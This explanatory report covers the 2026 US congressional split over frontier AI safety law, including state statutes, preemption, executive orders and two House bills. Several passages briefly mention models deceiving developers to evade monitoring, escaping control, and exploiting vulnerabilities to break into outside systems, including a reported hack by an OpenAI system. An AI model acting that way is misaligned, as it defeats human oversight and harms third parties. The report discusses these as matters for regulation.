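# The division in Congress over frontier AI safety oversight, November 2026

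## What Congress is deciding and how a federal AI law is made

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 19 November 2026, members of the House of Representatives published two plans for one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The full text was to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act. The same day, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate.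 He called for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a Senate committee devoted to AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). As of 6 December, none of these proposals was law.

Congress has to decide what frontier AI developers must do and who will enforce those requirements. It also has to decide what happens to state law, because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted their own rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these state rules in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

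### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, but a statute needs a more precise definition because a company has to know in advance whether the law covers it. Legislators therefore use the amount of computation that went into training, which can be measured. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any substantial later modification. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months, so a company would not cross it by accident. The model must also be a "foundation model", meaning one with broad training data and a wide range of possible uses, so a system that only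 forecasts the weather is excluded however large it is.

According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model or has begun to. Because the definition includes entities that have only begun training, duties can apply before there is a product to sell.

Computation is an imperfect measure of a model's danger. Engineers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation, so a threshold that covers every worrying model this year may miss some in a few years. The July bill requires the regulator to account for these efficiency gains but allows it only to raise the threshold, and covering the missed models would mean lowering it.

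The case for singling out these companies rests on catastrophic risk, the danger that a model will cause mass death or injury or very large damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the California threshold as more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Its examples include a model that generates designs for novel biological weapons and one that runs large attacks on power grids or financial systems. The July bill uses the same two figures, though it counts serious injuries along with deaths. It excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so it covers only the danger a model adds. Few companies can build such models, and a practical reason to regulate them rather than their users is that no regulator can recall a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) once they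 have leaked.

For most of 2025 this argument had little influence in the White House. Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), dates the shift to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Before then, by Bullock's account, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks and trying to displace state safety laws. Some leading Republicans remained unpersuaded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. But Johnson was arguing against a halt to development, and most of the tools under discussion are much milder than that.

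### What oversight can consist of

The lightest tool is to require a developer to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, California requires the plan to cover internal governance, security for unreleased weights and the response to incidents, among other things. Publication has some force when the law also obliges the company to follow its plan, as the July bill would, because breaking it is then a violation. But the company still decides most of what it promises, which is the main complaint in a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The coalition wants "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards.

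"Outside evaluation" can mean several kinds of review, and much of the disagreement is about which kind to require. An auditor may check only whether a company follows its own framework, and the July bill would require an audit of that kind every year. A company could pass that audit by following a weak framework. The July bill would also have independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license, judge whether the framework is adequate. Evaluators can also test the model itself, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to do so, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

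It is unclear whether private firms can do this work. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government must do the checking first and hand it over gradually, if at all. Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. The July bill would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but it would still let the developer pay the auditor's fee. Companies pay their financial auditors in the same way, and that arrangement has a mixed record.

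Regulators learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. The July bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and actual catastrophic harm. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such reports are easy to require, but a company can report only the incidents it notices, which is a real limitation when the model is deceiving it.

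A law can also give the government power to compel developers through orders and fines. A corrective order instructs a developer to fix a specified failure to reduce risk. An emergency order temporarily suspends or restricts a model because the danger is immediate. Civil penalties are fines and carry no prison time. A company with billions in revenue may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. An order stops the conduct, but an official has to decide quickly on little evidence and may be wrong, so proposals with strong orders tend to include procedures for contesting them. Licensing goes further. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act of Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

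### The testing office that already exists

The federal government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. The department set it up in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Senator Hickenlooper still used the old name in a statement on his office's press page in February 2026, when he and three colleagues reintroduced a bill to authorize CAISI.

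Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, and no statute lets the office compel a company to submit a model, repair a flaw or delay a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in 2026, created a review of frontier models before release. That review is also voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), but it may not feel voluntary to companies. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's handling of individual models was unpredictable, and Hashim and colleagues even say that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalize current practice.

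CAISI is also vulnerable because the administration created it by its own decision and can close it the same way. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released earlier that month, contained similar language. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Making the office permanent would not by itself give it power over developers, which would require separate, more contentious provisions.

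### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also deliberately displace state law. Both are called preemption. How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a national rule that states may not exceed.

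Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident, and Congress then passes a law giving them 72. Under a federal floor, a developer operating in that state must still report to it within 24 hours. Under a federal ceiling, the federal deadline replaces the state's, and the developer has 72 hours everywhere. The table also covers a state with a looser rule and a state with none.

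| The state's own deadline | Time to report under a 72-hour federal floor | Time to report under a 72-hour federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| 96 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| No rule | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Only the first row differs. A state with lax rules or none ends up under the same rules either way, so the dispute over preemption is only about states that want to be stricter than Congress.

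Preemption can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, including matters the federal law doesn't address. The Great American AI Act leaned toward this broader approach. Under the wording quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, no state could for three years "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws of the kind the bill covered. DLA Piper thought the clause could preempt all three state frontier laws.

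The argument for a ceiling is that it would make the rules uniform. A developer sells the same model in fifty states and can hardly train a separate version for each, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. The argument against a ceiling is that a uniform rule is worth little if it is weak. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because of what it would do to state laws. Both House plans of 19 November would set a floor instead. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Hashim and colleagues say that Trahan's revised bill would not preempt stronger state laws either.

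### From outline to statute

Formally, a bill does not exist until a member of Congress introduces it. The documents that circulate beforehand vary widely in how much they commit anyone to. An outline states intentions. A section-by-section summary describes a legal text clause by clause, but a court would never read it in place of the text, where a single word, such as "may" instead of "shall", can turn a requirement described in the summary into an option. A discussion draft contains legal wording, which its sponsors publish so that others can object to it. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, and Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) note in *US Federal* that its sponsors were seeking feedback before formally introducing it. The SAFE AI Act went from outline to discussion draft on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service also carried.

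When a bill is introduced, it gets a number and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Committee members may hold hearings and then a markup, the session where they amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills never get a markup. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the bill, was pressing for a September markup. In the middle of that month, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to reach the floor of either chamber.

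The floor is where the full chamber votes. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, but the majority party's leaders largely control which bills come up, so the Speaker can stop a bill by not bringing it to a vote.

The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate so that the vote can happen normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the new Democratic majority has 56 seats at most, which would leave it at least four short. Senators can skip this procedure by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks that. Even a bill that passes by unanimous consent can take months. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the Commerce Committee received one such Senate bill in November 2025, approved it in February 2026 and reported it to the full Senate only in late April.

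Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. A veto of AI legislation is a real possibility, since in September Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. Sponsors who doubt that a bill can become law on its own sometimes attach it to a larger one that Congress is likely to pass anyway.

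Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about six weeks after the two House plans appeared. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill in the 120th, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The membership will also have changed, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The November documents can therefore reasonably be read mainly as bids for the next Congress. The day after Hickenlooper's letter, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to put guardrails in place quickly once the new Congress sits.

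## State frontier AI laws and the federal effort to displace them, 2025 to mid-2026

The state laws at issue are statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which a federal floor would leave in place and a federal ceiling would remove. California's grew out of SB 1047, a bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and cloud computing companies to monitor their customers' AI development.

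Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure and has none of these provisions. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment that brought it closer to California's law on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

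Some of the largest developers supported these state bills. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill.

### What the three laws have in common

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of their wording with the California law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company can't stay below the revenue threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary.

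All three also define catastrophic risk the same way, with the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars given earlier. (California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although the Brookings summary mentions only deaths.) The harm must come from a single incident that involves one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

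A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

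Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of release. A smaller developer's report can be basic, covering the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

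None of the three laws lets a state block a release, order a repair or take a model for testing. The main sanction is a fine, which the state's attorney general must seek in court, and the clauses that set these fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report and notify the state of incidents, but it faces no fine under these clauses if it doesn't. This gap matters little while only rich companies can afford to train frontier models, but it will matter more as computation gets cheaper.

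### Where the laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
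| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

No state is strictest on everything. New York and Illinois are much stricter than California on incident reports, with a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days. California's period runs from the discovery of the incident, while Illinois's runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That should come earlier, because a company can suspect a theft for weeks before confirming it. New York's text refers to a reasonable belief or a firm determination, so it is arguable which one starts the period. In all three states, if there is an imminent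 risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. Every year a large developer must hire an outside firm to check its compliance. The firm can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Like the yearly audit in the July bill, the Illinois audit checks only compliance, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

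Whistleblower protection is harder to rank. California and Illinois both protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel for reporting internally. Under an additional California rule, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

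Illinois appears to offer stronger protection to employees outside the safety team. Its general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial danger to public health or safety, and SB 315 extends that protection to reports of violations of the new law. California's general statute protects reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer outside the safety team has weaker protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The Assembly's analysis confirms that one of those amendments removed contractors. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labor law.

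New York is the strictest of the three states in a less visible way, because it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while the other two require only how the developer "approaches" it. New York's new office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the state could tighten its requirements without new legislation. California's agency has much narrower rulemaking power under SB 53.

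New York and Illinois also require something close to registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file saying who owns the company and whom to contact. It must also pay a share of the program's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This requirement is the closest thing to a license in any of the three laws, but neither act lets officials refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

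The fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that could be fined, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, would lose about 0.2 percent of that revenue to a $1 million fine and 0.6 percent to a $3 million fine. The laws set these limits per violation, so a developer could owe more for multiple violations. California's limit was $10 million until late amendments cut it, according to the Assembly's analysis.

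By 2028, a company operating in all three states would have to meet the strictest rule on each point: Illinois's audit, the 72-hour report and New York's more detailed framework. In the debate over the House plans, "stricter state law" refers more to this combination than to any one statute.

The states have also prepared for a federal law. Each state law lets a developer meet certain duties by complying with a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California and New York this applies to incident reporting, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required equivalent independent audits. The 15-day federal reporting deadline proposed in the Great American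 AI Act would match California's but would hardly count as equivalent to a 72-hour deadline. Developers would then have to meet both deadlines unless Congress preempted the state rules.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a track record so far. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (10 November 2026), is the fullest review of it. The title is their name for the law's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and verifies what they disclose. The approach is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can use.

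According to the report, risks that were hypothetical when the law passed were documented during its first year. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without authorization. The report calls the law "a critical first step" but lists much unfinished work. California needs to improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be are still open questions.

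Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the expert group whose 2025 report for Newsom first set out "trust but verify", and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. These ties make their praise for the design less informative, but give some weight to their admission that incident reporting needs work.

One reason is that the law counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and copied files without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage reached the catastrophic level, or if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators chose this limit late in the process. According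 to the Assembly's analysis, the final changes included narrowing some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that this limit had kept SB 53 from covering a hack by an OpenAI system. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, called the gap a mistake. New York and Illinois copied California’s definition, so their laws would not have required a report either, despite their shorter deadlines.

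The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. Until then, people outside the state government and the companies cannot tell whether the reporting system has uncovered many incidents.

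Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that the law has no systematic way of checking whether companies keep their commitments, so the state would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". John Bailey's October 2026 comparison of the three statutes for AEI is more favorable. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case against prescribing safety measures in a statute, but it doesn't justify telling the state about a break-in only if somebody gets hurt. A supporter of transparency could well want the definition widened.

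California has already begun to go further. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the day before the two House plans appeared, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A federal law that leaves stricter state rules in place might therefore preserve requirements that go well beyond SB 53.

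### The 2025 moratorium

The federal effort to stop such laws began before any of them were enacted. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass without 60 votes. The moratorium would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Laws that made AI easier to deploy would have survived. No federal safety standard existed to replace the state rules, so AI would have gone mostly unregulated for ten years.

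The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly because provisions in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget. Negotiators then tried a five-year compromise, which failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The proposal was also so broad that it threatened state laws on child safety and deepfakes, which many Republicans support. The vote is good evidence that a blanket ban on state AI laws could not pass without federal rules to replace them. It is much weaker evidence about the prospects of a narrower law that displaced only state frontier safety rules and replaced them with federal ones.

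### The executive order of December 2025

When Congress would not act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot itself override a state statute, so the order provided several other ways to put pressure on the states.

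The order directed the Attorney General to create, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt it. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list onerous state AI laws within 90 days and to withhold some remaining broadband funds from states that have them, and it asked other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Commerce was to look for laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That objection could be raised against all three frontier laws, because they mostly require disclosure.

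Section 8 of the order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was not to preempt state rules on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or on other topics to be decided later. The listed exceptions do not include frontier safety. They apply only to the proposed legislation, so section 8 does not stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

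The legal arguments against a law like SB 53 are not strong. A state law can conflict with federal law only if a federal law covers the subject, and none covers frontier safety. The argument that such a law burdens interstate commerce became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A First Amendment challenge may be more promising, since courts are often suspicious of laws that compel companies to speak. The most likely target is the requirement to publish a framework, while confidential incident reports to a state agency would be easier to defend.

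The Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026. The clearest sign of its work so far is in Colorado, where the order had criticized the state's law on discrimination by AI systems by name. *AI state legislation*, an unsigned online digest, mentions a court that let the Justice Department join a case and suspended enforcement while the case continued. It also reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado's law on 27 April 2026, about two months before it was due to take effect. An unsigned digest is weak evidence, and it does not show how much of this the task force caused. The Colorado law covers unfair decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would settle little about catastrophic risk.

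The order may have achieved more by threatening funding. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas. That probably overstates its effect in Colorado, where legislators had postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order, because they could not agree on how to rewrite it. The center also finds that the order did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul and Pritzker signed theirs after it came out, and in late October 2026 Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed New York's framework requirement as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

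Threats to withhold broadband money may have less effect on states with large economies. Leading developers' support for some of these laws probably also helped the states, because it left the administration defending companies from rules they had said they could accept.

### The executive order of June 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the administration took up frontier risk itself. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary review described earlier, in which officials assess models for dangers to national security and cybersecurity before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so companies don't need federal permission to release a model.

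The White House and the three states agree on licensing, since no state law requires approval before release either. The states require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but state officials do not get to examine the model. The June order allows federal experts to examine it, but only with the company's consent, and the public may never learn what they found. A company that follows both regimes gives the federal government early access to its model and gives the states a written account of its risks. The two regimes are fairly compatible, which weakens the claim that state frontier laws obstruct federal policy.

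The order still did not resolve the administration's dispute with the states, because only Congress can replace the state laws with a national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that had actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but it also identifies signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with further bills in states such as Michigan. Two days after the June order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as an attempt to turn the three states' regime into federal law, although its preemption clause would have suspended much of the states' legislation.

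## The first House bill, June to July 2026

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that preempted state AI laws. By Bullock's account, Lori Trahan agreed and gave the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos as her reason. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, but he now accepted binding duties for developers. Trahan had favored stricter oversight but accepted broad preemption of state law. Neither seemed to have the backing of party leaders when they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026.

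### The June draft and its rejection

Only the first of the draft's four titles dealt mainly with frontier models. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The frontier title of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an IVO to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI would license the IVOs and receive the reports, with an authorized budget of $100 million a year. CAISI was then getting $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

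In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said that this would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock would have accepted a one-for-one trade of state frontier rules for federal equivalents. But no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he doubted that a court would read it narrowly enough to limit it to such a trade.

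House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours. Co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They probably didn't object to all of it, since DLA Piper's list of the bills folded into the draft includes two by Lieu and one by Foushee. Lieu later complained that the draft left out many issues and said the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

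Advocacy groups mostly objected to the preemption. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter to congressional leaders, conceded that some provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass those on their own merits. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The tech industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but disliked what it called an "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reported. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A revision could not easily satisfy both the opponents who thought the draft too weak and those who thought it too strict.

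### What changed in seven weeks

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the July bill with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. They dropped the draft's workforce, cybersecurity and research titles. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions".

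| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | More than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | No minimum revenue |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
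| Emergency orders | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no money authorized |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside review and incident reporting |
| Duration | Three years for preemption and the main federal duties | No expiry date |

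The sponsors strengthened the draft in some ways and weakened it in others. The July bill would give the government a way to stop a dangerous model and tell it of incidents much sooner, but it would require fewer companies to have an IVO and dropped the protection for employees. Some smaller edits also narrowed the bill. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The July bill replaced that with actual catastrophic harm and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, so a developer whose safeguards failed without either result might have nothing to report.

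### Which developers the July bill covers

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers the bill covers, and larger developers have heavier duties. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both tests to enter a tier. The figures include its affiliates and are recalculated monthly, so a company can move up a tier mid-year. It then has 90 days to comply, or longer if the duties have not yet taken effect.

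Consider three invented companies that have each trained a frontier model.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer only | Transparency and incident reports |
| Birch | $3 billion | $12 billion | Large | The same, plus a framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular risk summaries |
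| Cedar | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large | The same as Birch, plus an IVO |

Alder spends twice what the large tier requires, but its revenue is $10 million below the tier's minimum, so it needs no safety framework or auditor. The July bill still requires more of Alder than the June draft, which did not cover companies with so little revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell can train a model as dangerous as anyone's, and the July bill only partly addresses that case. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to research and development investment, but Alder's spending alone does not place it in the large tier.

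Birch is better off under the July bill than under the June draft, which would have required it to hire an IVO if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the last calendar year. Under the July bill, an ordinary auditor would check only whether Birch followed its own framework.

### Catastrophic risk and acceptable mitigation

The July bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but adds cyber weapons to the usual list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so the definition would not cover a model that only caused a stock market crash.

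Under the exclusion for publicly available information, a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same information, but it can't cite another company's foundation model. This limit is sensible because otherwise each developer could excuse its own model by citing a rival's.

The definition of "acceptable" mitigation matters more, because IVOs would judge the largest companies by it. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths, could pass if the assessor expected it to save a hundred lives through better medicines. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk and gives no method for comparing deaths with commercial or scientific benefits.

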